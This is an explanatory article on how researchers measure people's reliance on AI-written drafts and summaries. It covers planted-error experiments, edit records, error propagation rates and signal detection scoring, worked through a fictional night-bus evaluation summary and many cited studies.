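# Measuring reliance on AI-written drafts and summaries with planted errors and edit records

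## Why drafts and summaries need their own measures of reliance

Reliance on an artificial intelligence (AI) system means using its output in one's own work or decisions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce first drafts and summaries for doctors, consultants, lawyers and students, who read the text, edit it as they see fit and submit the result under their own names. The models make errors and leave things out. Whether those mistakes end up in a patient's record or a court filing depends partly on what the reader does with the text.

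Researchers measure reliance on AI-written drafts and summaries in three main ways. They plant known errors in an AI text and count how many the reviewers catch. They record how people edit the text and how much of it they keep. They also trace a model's errors into finished work. Older research measures reliance on single pieces of advice, and its measures do not work well for a page of prose.

### Reliance and trust

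Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is an act that an observer can record. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, take this distinction from Lee and See's 2004 article on trust in automation, in which trust predicts reliance but is not the same thing. An official who distrusts a summary may still use it because she has no time to read the original. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

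Overreliance is keeping AI content that is wrong, and underreliance is discarding AI content that is right or changing it needlessly. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described the same two failures in the use of automation generally and called them misuse and disuse. For tasks with no agreed right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues also propose a definition based on outcome, in which a person overrelies if she uses the model and does not get the result she wanted. This definition suits career advice but works less well for summaries, because it would not count a false figure that happened to do no harm, and a researcher might wait weeks to learn whether the figure had done any.

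### Agreement and switch rates

The usual experiment comes from research on how people take advice from one another. A participant answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 had participants decide in steps like these. Two rates summarise what happens:

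- agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers
- switch rate = answers that the participant changes to match the AI's ÷ answers on which the participant and the AI first disagreed

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used batches of six logic questions, each with four options, and set the AI's advice to be right on four questions and wrong on two. Suppose two participants, Ana and Ben, give identical first answers to one batch.

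| Questions | First answer (both) | AI's answer | Ana's final answer | Ben's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 and 4 | wrong | right | right (switches) | wrong (stays) |
| 5 and 6 | right | wrong | right (stays) | wrong (switches) |

Ana and Ben each end up with the AI's answer on four of six questions, an agreement rate of 67%. Each first disagreed with the AI on four questions and switched to the AI's answer on two of them, a switch rate of 50%. But Ana finishes with six right answers and Ben with two.

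Raees and Papangelis make the same point in general terms, noting that neither rate takes account of whether the advice was correct. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the agreement rate includes cases where people already had the AI's answer and did not need to rely on it, as with Ana and Ben on questions 1 and 2.

To account for correctness, researchers use two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Ana scores 100% on both, and Ben scores zero on both. Researchers also still use plain agreement and switch rates. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment that gave people advice from several AI systems at once. When the systems were unanimous, participants on one task had an average agreement rate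 of 0.99 and a switch rate of 0.88.

All of these measures work best with a first answer and a single piece of advice, and the versions that account for correctness also need a known right answer.

### What goes wrong with a draft

Suppose a city's transport office has a 60-page evaluation of a night-bus pilot, and a language model summarises it in 20 claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own against the source. Eighteen are true. Claim 7 puts the rise in passengers at 14%, but the figure in the evaluation is 4%. According to claim 15, the evaluators surveyed riders on every route, but they surveyed riders on only three. The summary also omits the important fact that the grant paying for the pilot ends in March. An analyst has to turn this summary into a briefing for the city council.

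Before the analyst read claim 7, she had no opinion on how fast passenger numbers had grown, so nobody can say whether she changed her answer. For experiments on single decisions where no first answers were recorded, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group who decided without the AI. The share of that group who disagreed with the AI's recommendation is the room for change, and the difference between their decisions and those of people who saw the advice is the change itself. Two groups of summary writers would be harder to compare, because people who summarised the 60 pages unaided would pick different facts and word them differently.

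In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried something similar with whole texts. They had 47 people write about a short story and scored how closely each response resembled an AI suggestion, whether or not the writer had seen it. On a scale of similarity in meaning from −1 to 1, responses averaged 0.64 without the suggestion and 0.68 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the resemblance came from writing about the same story. Welzel and Vincent call such overlap "adoption" and use "overreliance" only when someone has shown that the overlap does harm.

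A draft also holds many claims, and the analyst can keep some and drop others. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a person may rely on a word, a sentence or the general direction of a text, and may accept the direction while doubting a particular fact. An agreement rate that treats each of the 20 claims as a separate piece of advice would not show whether the analyst kept the right ones. An analyst who corrected the two false claims, 7 and 15, and kept the rest would score 18 out of 20, or 90%, the same as an analyst who kept both false claims and struck out two true ones.

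People sometimes combine their own answer with the model's instead of choosing one. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people each complete eight tasks, writing support-desk answers from a reference document with a model's help. Participants often left their own correct answer in place and added the model's after it, even when the two contradicted each other. A switch rate has no category for this, even though the researchers had the person's own answer to compare with the final one.

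The missing grant deadline is even harder to measure. No claim in the summary mentions it, so the analyst has nothing to agree with or reject, and an agreement rate over the 20 claims leaves it out. An analyst who corrected both false claims but never learned of the deadline would get the same score as one who also read the whole evaluation and added the deadline.

The remaining requirement is a known right answer, which only some kinds of writing have. Hossain and Nawmi argue that academic writing has none, so they built a 20-item questionnaire about how students use AI tools and gave it to 382 undergraduates. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, likewise confine the standard measures to tasks with a definite best answer and expect open-ended tasks to need more refined ones. A factual summary has no single best wording, but a reader can check whether claim 7 is true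 against the 60-page evaluation. Planting errors depends on this kind of check, so the method is much less useful for an essay whose merits are a matter of judgement.

### Three records of the same summary

Suppose the analyst looks up claim 7 and corrects it to 4%. She writes "sure?" beside claim 15, runs out of time and leaves the claim unchanged. She changes claim 11, which was true, into something false because she misremembers a route. She deletes two true claims to save space and rewords four more without changing their meaning. She never notices that the deadline is missing. Her manager then cuts claim 15 to fit the briefing on one page and sends the briefing to the council.

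| Event | Planted-error score | Edit record | Errors in the final briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst corrects claim 7 (false) | noticed and repaired | one claim changed | gone |
| Analyst queries claim 15 (false) but keeps it; manager cuts it | noticed, not repaired | claim kept | gone |
| Nobody adds the grant deadline | missed | no entry | still missing |
| Analyst makes claim 11 (true) false | one false alarm | one claim changed | no entry, since the model got it right |
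| Analyst deletes two true claims | no entry | two claims removed | no entry |
| Analyst rewords four true claims | no entry | four claims reworded | no entry |
| Analyst leaves eleven true claims alone | no entry | eleven claims kept | no entry |

If a researcher had planted the three errors, the analyst's detection rate, the share of planted errors that a reviewer notices, would be two in three. Her correction rate, the share that she repairs in the text she hands in, would be one in three. She would also have one false alarm among 18 true claims. A false alarm is a correct claim that a reviewer marks as wrong or changes so that it becomes wrong. A stricter researcher might not count a query in the margin as noticing an error, which would lower the analyst's detection rate to one in three.

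An edit trace is the record of how a draft changed, either a comparison of the first and last versions or a log of every keystroke in between. By this measure, the analyst kept 16 of the 20 claims, or 80%, but one of those, claim 15, is false. Her repair of claim 7 and her damage to claim 11 look alike in the trace, since each is a sentence with one detail altered. The trace alone also doesn't show whether her two deletions were underreliance or sensible cuts. Counting words instead of claims would give a different figure, because she reworded four of the claims.

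The propagation rate is the share of errors in the AI text that remain in the finished product. Here it is one in three, because only the missing deadline, of the three errors, reached the council. It would have been two in three if the manager had not cut claim 15 to meet a page limit, and nobody had established that the claim was false. The analyst's own mistake in claim 11 also reached the council, but the rate excludes it because it was not in the AI text.

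### Scepticism, checking and relying

The analyst doubted claim 15 and kept it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review covering people who use chatbots and similar assistants to get something done, distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the person finds the error. Reliance is whether the response affects what the person decides. The analyst checked claim 7, found the error and did not rely on the claim. She was sceptical of claim 15 but relied on it without checking. People can also reject a true statement without checking it.

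Blanchard and colleagues found that studies mostly record the last step, reliance. All 18 studies in their summary table examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning or a highlighted phrase changes what people accept, researchers have usually inferred that it made them more sceptical. But acceptance could change without a change in scepticism, or the reverse. In one experiment in the review, an intervention about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements. Few of the 18 studies had people work from a draft, so the counts describe research on AI advice more broadly, but the distinction between scepticism and reliance also applies to each claim in a summary.

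Planted errors are best at detecting successful verification. A reviewer who corrects a planted 14% to 4% has almost certainly looked up the figure, unless she already knew it. A missed error is much less informative, because the reviewer may never have doubted the claim, may have doubted it but not looked, or may have looked in the wrong chapter. The correction rate is also evidence about reliance, since a reviewer who leaves an error in the text has relied on it.

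Edit records are evidence of reliance because they show what the person kept. Comparing the first and last versions doesn't show whether the person checked the text. A fuller log can include evidence of checking if the software also records when the person opens the source document and how long they stay there. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that behavioural traces such as consulting a source may show checking more directly than the final decision does, though opening a document is only an attempt to check.

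Tracing errors into finished work measures only reliance, and only the combined reliance of everyone who handled the text. If an analyst and a manager both worked on a briefing, we can't tell from the final version how much each relied on the AI.

Scepticism is the hardest of these to observe with any of the methods. The analyst's doubt about claim 15 is on record because she wrote a word in the margin and the researcher had a rule for counting it. If she had only paused over the sentence and moved on, the researcher would have had to ask her to learn of her doubt.

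## How errors are planted in AI text

The practice of planting errors in a text to see whether reviewers catch them is older than AI writing, and people in other fields ran into many of its difficulties first.

### Earlier uses

Software testers were planting errors by the early 1970s. One tester adds known bugs to a program, and colleagues search for bugs without knowing where the added ones are. The share of added bugs they find suggests what share of the program's original bugs they have found. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky list this technique as error seeding in *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, a survey of testing methods from the US National Bureau of Standards.

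Medical editors have also planted errors to test peer reviewers. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a history of the subject. The *BMJ* later sent its reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

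Researchers have also used altered papers for teaching. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* reports a trial with trainee doctors that used five published papers, altered with permission from the journal and the papers' authors. The researchers added ten errors to each paper by breaking reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper on a given kind of study must state. They chose papers from 2004 to 2007, which the trainees were unlikely to have read.

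Airports plant fake threats because real ones are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags. Many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Some of the projected images look unrealistic, and a screener who recognises a fake by its flaws may still miss a real gun, just as a reader who spots an unrealistic planted error in a text may still miss a real one.

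### Checking the clean text

Researchers start with a text that has no errors. If they overlook a mistake in it and a reviewer corrects that mistake, they will record the correction as a false alarm, as though the reviewer had changed a true claim.

Researchers need to check that the source supports every claim in the summary and that the summary includes every important fact from the source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, made both checks on medical notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of consultations with family doctors. They recruited 50 doctors, who worked on an annotation platform called CREOLA. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also marked as omissions any clinically relevant sentences in the transcript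 that were missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

Using a language model for the check would be cheaper. *InFi-Check* (2026) prompted a model to answer yes or no to whether a document fully supported a summary. But models can also miss errors. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) planted mistakes in a table that people had compiled from ten documents and asked a model to review it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed every entry moved to the wrong row or column, and it cited page numbers to support those entries. A model can do a first pass, but a person still has to compare the text with the source.

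### Choosing the error types

Most planted errors in summaries belong to one of five types. The examples below use the night-bus evaluation from the previous section.

| Type | What the evaluation supports | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Altered fact | Passenger numbers rose by 4%. | Passenger numbers rose by 14%. |
| Unsupported addition | The buses ran until 4 a.m. | The buses ran until 4 a.m. and reduced drink-driving. |
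| Wrong attribution | The drivers' union asked for more night staff. | The evaluators asked for more night staff. |
| Overstated certainty | The pilot may have reduced taxi use. | The pilot reduced taxi use. |
| Omission | The grant paying for the pilot ends in March. | The summary does not mention the grant. |

A reviewer has to check for each of these errors differently. She can look up the 14% in one place, but to reject the claim about drink-driving she has to confirm that none of the 60 pages supports it. A quick search can miss the wrong attribution, because the evaluation mentions both the evaluators and the request for staff. To notice the missing grant, she has to read the source and look for what the summary leaves out.

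Researchers use similar types of error to test AI systems as reviewers of scientific papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold, and a method that "performs comparably to prior methods" into one that "consistently surpasses all prior methods". *InFi-Check* overstates certainty more subtly, changing a forecast that 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion at the box office into a statement that it had reached that figure. Model-written summaries also sometimes overstate results unprompted, according to earlier work cited in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries.

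The mix of planted error types should resemble the mistakes that models make in the same kind of work. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences, of which 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, where the note contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. The rest were errors of context or cause. Omissions were far more common than hallucinations. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians assessed summaries of 30 hospital discharge letters. Missing information was the most common error, and the medication section had the most hallucinations. Planting only wrong numbers would therefore leave out the most common error in both studies.

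People and models make different mistakes, so a record of human errors is a poor guide to which errors to plant in AI text. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted published corrections into categories and then created artificial errors to match. The same method would work for AI drafts if an organisation kept a list of the mistakes its staff had corrected in them.

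### Writing the errors

A planted error should read like the sentences around it, which usually means changing as few words as possible. It should also agree with the rest of the summary. If the night-bus summary mentions passenger growth twice and the researcher alters only one mention, a reviewer can spot the contradiction without opening the evaluation. Researchers sometimes want a contradiction. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* left the correct statement elsewhere in the paper under review, because the AI reviewers had only that paper to go on. When reviewers have a separate source, a contradiction inside the summary tests proofreading more than checking against the source.

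Researchers now often have a language model write the errors. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) did this to test software that scores AI-drafted radiology reports. They had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, rewrite each of 100 CT scan reports in three versions. Each version contained zero to seven planted errors, which the researchers spread over nine categories and matched to the report's content. For instance, they planted an error about change since an earlier scan only if the report mentioned one. The three versions shared a style and were similar in length, and the researchers told the model to leave other measurements, negations and hedges alone. A separate model pass then compared each version with the plan. Of 1,075 planned errors, 1,072 appeared in the text.

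Even errors inserted as planned can read awkwardly. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers used a model to insert contradictions into scientific papers and asked people to rate 50 of the insertions. The raters found that 34% did not flow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. The researchers point out that any insertion can disturb a passage, even one written by a person. If a third of the errors in an experiment with human reviewers read this awkwardly, some reviewers would catch them without checking anything, and the detection rate would be too high.

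To test for this, researchers can give the altered summary, without the source, to people who don't know about the experiment and ask them to mark sentences that seem out of place. If they mark the planted claims more often than the others, the wording is giving the errors away. Some errors will still stand out because they are implausible, and the researchers have to decide whether a real model would have made them.

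### Testing difficulty and severity

Before the main experiment, a few people from the same profession as the participants should look for the errors with the source open and plenty of time. An error that none of them finds may be ambiguous, or the source may not contradict it clearly enough. An error that all of them find immediately will do little to distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

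Severity also needs an independent check. Corbière and colleagues intended every planted error to be clinically significant, meaning that it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Four radiologists, two per report, then compared the 300 rewritten reports with the originals without knowing which errors had been planted. Of all the errors they logged, they rated only 29% significant. Hallucinated findings made up more than half of the errors, and the radiologists judged 71% of these insignificant. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. For example, inventing a harmless cyst makes a report wrong but doesn't change the patient's treatment.

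The radiologists logged almost no errors in reports without planted ones, so their ratings mostly concern the planted errors. They also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means that two radiologists ranked the reports identically by number of errors and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated, agreement was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. The researchers' plan was therefore a poor guide to severity, and so is any one expert's opinion.

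The severity of planted errors matters for measuring reliance because a reviewer who leaves a harmless error in a draft may have seen it and decided it wasn't worth the time. If the researchers had labelled it serious, they would report her as missing a serious error. To avoid this, they can ask several practitioners who did not write the errors to rate each one in advance. For medical notes, the raters could use Asgari and colleagues' question, which asks whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. The researchers can then rewrite the trivial errors or report results separately by rated severity.

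### Placing the errors and adding clean texts

Real errors are not spread evenly. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which often contains instructions for colleagues and patients. To make planted errors realistic, researchers can put them where models tend to make them. To compare error types, they need to vary the position of each type, because a reviewer may read the first paragraph more carefully than the last, and an error type that always came first would look easier to catch.

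A simple way to plant errors is to make two versions of the same summary. In one, claim 7 is false and claim 15 is true, and in the other it is the reverse. Each version goes to half of the participants. The researchers can then compare how often people challenge claim 7 when it is false and when it is true.

Some texts should have no planted errors. If every text contains one, participants may work this out and keep looking until they find it, and someone who distrusts everything would seem to be an excellent reviewer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making people think harder about AI-assisted writing. Its 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts in three tasks with one error each and two with none.

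Texts without planted errors also help researchers check whether they introduced mistakes while preparing the material. Sixteen of the 300 radiology reports had no planted errors. In 32 readings of those reports, the radiologists logged three errors, none of them significant, which is good evidence that the rewriting had introduced few mistakes.

### How many errors to plant

Measured error rates offer a starting point for planting errors. Asgari and colleagues annotated 12,999 sentences in 450 notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. Their omission rate of 3.45% is a share of the 49,590 transcript sentences, so the two percentages can't be added. Per note, there were about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. Doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, which is roughly one major hallucination per five notes and two major omissions per three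 notes.

Two of the 20 claims in the night-bus summary are false, a rate of 10%, which is about seven times the 1.47% hallucination rate in the notes. At the lower rate, a researcher would find one false claim in every three or four such summaries. She would need about 340 readings to observe 100 encounters with a false claim, and participants would spend most of their time on summaries with nothing false in them. If she planted two false claims in each summary, she would need 50 readings. This difference is the main reason researchers plant errors more densely than models make them.

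The rates vary widely with the model's instructions. The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, each with 25 notes. With one structured prompt, GPT-4 produced nine hallucinations in 25 notes. When the researchers had it extract a list of facts before writing, it produced 54.

The figure is also old. It comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and studies of later models use other units. In Deschepper's study, clinicians approved 78% of the content items in summaries by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but an item might be an admission date or a whole list of drugs. Corbière and colleagues scored models that write radiology reports directly from scans. The best chest X-ray models made 0.37 significant errors per report on one dataset and 2.08 on another. Reading a scan is a different task from summarising a document, and neither study gives a rate per sentence for a 2026 model writing summaries. Researchers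 who want a realistic density can have the model they are studying write a batch of summaries and count its errors.

Planting many errors can also change the behaviour the experiment is supposed to measure. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. They paid a randomly drawn price only if their bid was at least that high, so they had no reason to bid less than the chance was worth to them. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

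An analyst who catches two false claims in her first AI summary may likewise check the next one harder than she would at work, or discard it and write her own. Her detection rate would then be higher than in her ordinary work. The diagram experiment gives only a rough idea of how strong this effect might be. Bids fell by only about a fifth while the failure rate rose fivefold. Participants also saw every failure, whereas people reviewing a draft react only to the errors they notice.

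A reasonable compromise is to plant few errors in each text and recruit more people. If three of the five night-bus summaries each contained one false claim, three in 100 claims would be false, about twice the rate in the medical notes. The researchers can also analyse each person's first summary separately, because no one has caught any errors before starting it.

### Fixed texts, live models and natural mistakes

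Errors can come from a fixed text, from a live model instructed to mislead, or from a model's ordinary mistakes. With a fixed text, the researchers prepare the draft in advance and every participant sees the same words. Ghosh and colleagues prompted a model to write plans and drafts containing errors, then inspected them by hand before use. A fixed text gives the most control, since the researchers can verify it, pilot it and rate its errors beforehand, and compare everyone's performance on the same mistake. But participants don't request the draft themselves, and they can't question the model about a doubtful sentence.

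Researchers can give a live model, which can answer participants' questions, hidden instructions to state that passenger numbers rose by 14% and to defend this false figure if challenged. They can then see whether participants who doubt the figure check the source or accept the model's reassurance. In a related experiment, included in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, Liu and colleagues injected plausible misinformation into a model's responses during everyday tasks. Researchers have less control over a live model than over a fixed text, because the model may drop the false claim, admit the error when challenged or make other mistakes that nobody planned. Each participant also gets a different conversation, so researchers have to read every transcript to establish which errors each person saw. Instructing a model to defend a falsehood also makes it more persistent than it might otherwise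 be, so the results may overstate how often people give in.

A model's own errors are the most realistic, because nobody has to guess what it would get wrong. Blanchard and colleagues list one study that used such errors, by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public used a model as a medical assistant in ten scenarios. But researchers have to find the errors before they can count how many a reviewer caught. Asgari and colleagues needed 50 doctors to annotate 450 notes, and clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In Deschepper's study, agreement between pairs of raters was only moderate (a median kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A model's own errors are also rare and vary from text to text, so two reviewers may face quite different tests.

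Researchers can combine the approaches by collecting a model's natural mistakes and planting them in a verified text. This gives them realistic errors and a known correct answer, but they can only reuse mistakes that someone has already caught, and those may be easier to spot.

### What participants know

Researchers who tell participants that a draft contains errors measure how well people can find errors when they try. Saying nothing comes closer to measuring what people do at work. A warning that the AI may make mistakes falls between the two and resembles the notices on many commercial chatbots.

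Not telling participants about planted errors usually means hiding the study's purpose. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), researchers told participants that they would judge the accuracy of AI-written text, but the study was about how people react to an AI that declines to answer. In a debriefing document, the researchers later disclosed this, explained that the responses had not come from a live system, and gave a contact for the study team. That cover story would not suit an experiment with planted errors, because it would prompt participants to look for mistakes. Asking them to turn the summary into a council briefing would reveal less about the purpose.

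Participants also need the source, or they would have to guess or rely on prior knowledge. The researchers should state how much time participants had, because having 20 minutes to check a 60-page document is a different test from having a whole afternoon.

The debriefing should list every planted error with its correction, so that participants don't leave believing a false claim, such as that the pilot reduced drink-driving. Debriefed participants are no longer suitable for a similar experiment because they will expect errors. Anthis and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and participants' consent before starting, and debriefed participants at the end.

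### Planting errors in live work

If researchers plant a wrong dose in a real patient's note and the doctor misses it, the patient may receive that dose. Airport screening tests avoid this danger because the false bomb exists only in the X-ray image. Most medical studies avoid it by keeping planted errors out of current patients' care. The discharge letters in Deschepper's study, for example, came from the records of dead patients, and doctors had altered them to prevent identification.

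Anyone who plants errors in live documents needs a way to remove them before the text is used. For the night-bus briefing, a researcher could hold the analyst's finished version, compare it with the list of planted errors and restore the correct claims before it goes to the council. This takes time and works only if the list is complete. The researcher also needs approval from an ethics board and from the organisation, and staff should at least know that such tests take place, if not when. The safeguards also have to protect those who have not agreed to take part, such as a city council or a patient.

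An ethics board will most readily approve planted errors that could do no harm, such as a misspelt street name. People checking the text often have good reason to ignore such errors, so their response to them is weak evidence of whether they would catch dangerous ones. Researchers can safely plant a wrong dose in a note about a past or invented case, but a doctor who knows that no patient is waiting may check the note less carefully, or more carefully because she suspects a test.

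## How the catching of planted errors is scored

After the reviewers hand in their edited summaries, the researchers score the edits. They need to decide what counts as catching an error and how to penalise a reviewer who catches errors by changing nearly everything.

### Four rates

Researchers can calculate four rates, where a sound claim is one that the source supports:

- detection rate = planted errors noticed ÷ all planted errors
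- correction rate = planted errors repaired ÷ all planted errors
- retained-error rate = planted errors still false or missing in the text handed in ÷ all planted errors
- false-alarm rate = sound claims marked as wrong, or made wrong ÷ all sound claims

Reviewers usually detect more errors than they correct. The analyst who queried claim 15, for example, left it in. A reviewer may also replace one wrong figure with another, or decide that the problem is someone else's job. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, one of which contained an out-of-place sentence. Forty-three noted it, most by underlining, circling or repeating the phrase, but only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department.

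A reviewer can also correct an error without detecting it, for example by rewriting a paragraph from the source and so restoring the right figure.

The measured detection rate depends on what researchers ask participants to do. Kates and colleagues asked physicians to describe abnormalities in the reports, but not whether they had seen an odd sentence. They acknowledge that some physicians may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it. Ghosh and colleagues had participants write feedback on an AI draft instead of editing it, then compared the feedback with a list of the planted errors. This gives a detection rate but no correction rate. Asking reviewers about each claim afterwards would reveal doubts they hadn't mentioned, but it might also raise doubts they didn't have before.

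Researchers should count false alarms the same way they count successes. If a success is a planted error that the reviewer repaired, a false alarm is a correct claim that she changed into a false one. If a success is a planted error that she marked in the margin, a false alarm is a correct claim that she marked.

### Partial repairs, deletions and omissions

The night-bus summary gave the rise in passengers as 14% when the evaluation said 4%. A reviewer could treat that claim in several ways.

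| What the reviewer does | Noticed | Repaired | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 14% to 4% | yes | yes | no |
| Changes 14% to 6% | yes | no | yes |
| Writes that numbers "rose slightly" | yes | depends on the rule | no |
| Writes "check" beside the claim and leaves it | yes | no | yes |
| Deletes the sentence | unclear | no | no |
| Leaves the sentence alone | no sign of it | no | yes |

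The simplest way to score a partial repair is to check the new wording against the source as though it were a new claim. If the source gives a 4% rise, "rose slightly" passes. A stricter rule requires the reviewer to restore the figure, and researchers can report the correction rate under both rules. Giving half marks is less useful, because an average of 50% could mean that reviewers fully repaired half of the errors or half-repaired all of them. A second person who doesn't know which group each reviewer was in should score the same texts independently.

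Reviewers may delete a planted error only to shorten the text, so researchers need to compare the deletion rates for planted errors and sound claims. If reviewers delete 24 of 160 planted errors (15%) and 64 of 640 sound claims (10%), they would probably have deleted about 16 of the errors anyway, so only about eight deletions suggest that they suspected an error. Researchers can report the percentages of errors repaired, deleted and retained, which add up to 100%.

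When the planted error is an omission, there is no sentence to correct, so researchers check whether the missing fact appears anywhere in the final text. Researchers should score omissions separately from false statements, because an omission has no matching correct claim that a participant could wrongly change, and therefore no natural false alarm.

A reviewer who doesn't add a missing fact may think it unimportant. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. For each omission, the researchers checked the notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same case, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item. They took this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. In an experiment where a summary omits a fact such as a grant deadline, researchers could give other reviewers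 a version that includes it and count how many cut it. If most do, failing to add it is hardly a mistake.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Suppose 40 reviewers each check a 20-claim summary in which four claims are false and 16 are true. Together, they have 160 chances to correct an error and 640 chances to wrongly change a true claim. They correct 72 errors (45%) and wrongly change 32 true claims (5%).

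The 45% alone is hard to interpret, because a reviewer can raise her correction rate by changing more of the text, whether or not it is wrong. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say that one of them is present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory and gives its formulas.

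Applied to a summary, the theory assumes that every claim gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. False claims seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and some sound claims look odder than some false ones. The reviewer changes a claim when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for false claims and for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. The formulas are:

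- d′ = z(correction rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −[z(correction rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. For the 40 reviewers, z(45%) is −0.126 and z(5%) is −1.645. Sensitivity is −0.126 + 1.645, or about 1.5, and the criterion c is 1.771 ÷ 2, or about 0.9.

A d′ of 0 would mean the reviewers could not tell false claims from sound ones. With a d′ of 1.5, a reviewer who saw one false claim and one sound claim side by side would pick out the false one about 86% of the time. A criterion of 0 would mean the reviewers leaned neither towards changing claims nor towards leaving them. Their criterion was 0.9, well above that, so they changed a claim only when they were quite suspicious of it.

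Their reluctance was sensible. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, they would have corrected 78% of the errors but spoiled 22% of the sound claims. An average summary, which started with four false claims, would then have ended up with 4.5, about 0.9 of them original and 3.6 new. With their actual criterion, it ended up with three, 2.2 original and 0.8 new.

These calculations assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of claim. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that nobody can test this with yes-or-no answers. Researchers can test it if reviewers also rate each claim on a scale, such as from "certainly true" to "certainly false".

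Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, used signal detection analysis to study whether students accepted a chatbot's answers. The 120 students answered 30 hard multiple-choice questions with help from a simulated chatbot that gave false answers to nine of them. The chatbot used polite phrases such as "with respect" with 52 students and a neutral tone with the other 68. The researchers counted accepting a true answer as a hit and accepting a false one as a false alarm. A "conservative" student here therefore accepts less from the AI, whereas a conservative reviewer of a summary changes less and so accepts more.

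The reported sensitivity was slightly higher in the polite group (0.80 against 0.79), and the criterion was more conservative (0.20 against 0.10). These figures are A′ and B″, substitutes for d′ and c that do not require bell-curve distributions. A′ runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. Researchers disagree about its use. Stanislaw and Todorov note that Macmillan and Creelman (1996) argued against it in *Triangles in ROC space*.

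A bigger problem is that the rates behind these scores don't fit the students' quiz results. The polite group had a reported hit rate of 62%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and an average quiz score of 69%. If the hit rate were a share of the 21 true answers and the false-alarm rate a share of the nine false ones, the students could have averaged at most 67%. To reach even that, they would have had to answer correctly every time they rejected a false answer, yet students without a chatbot scored only 39%.

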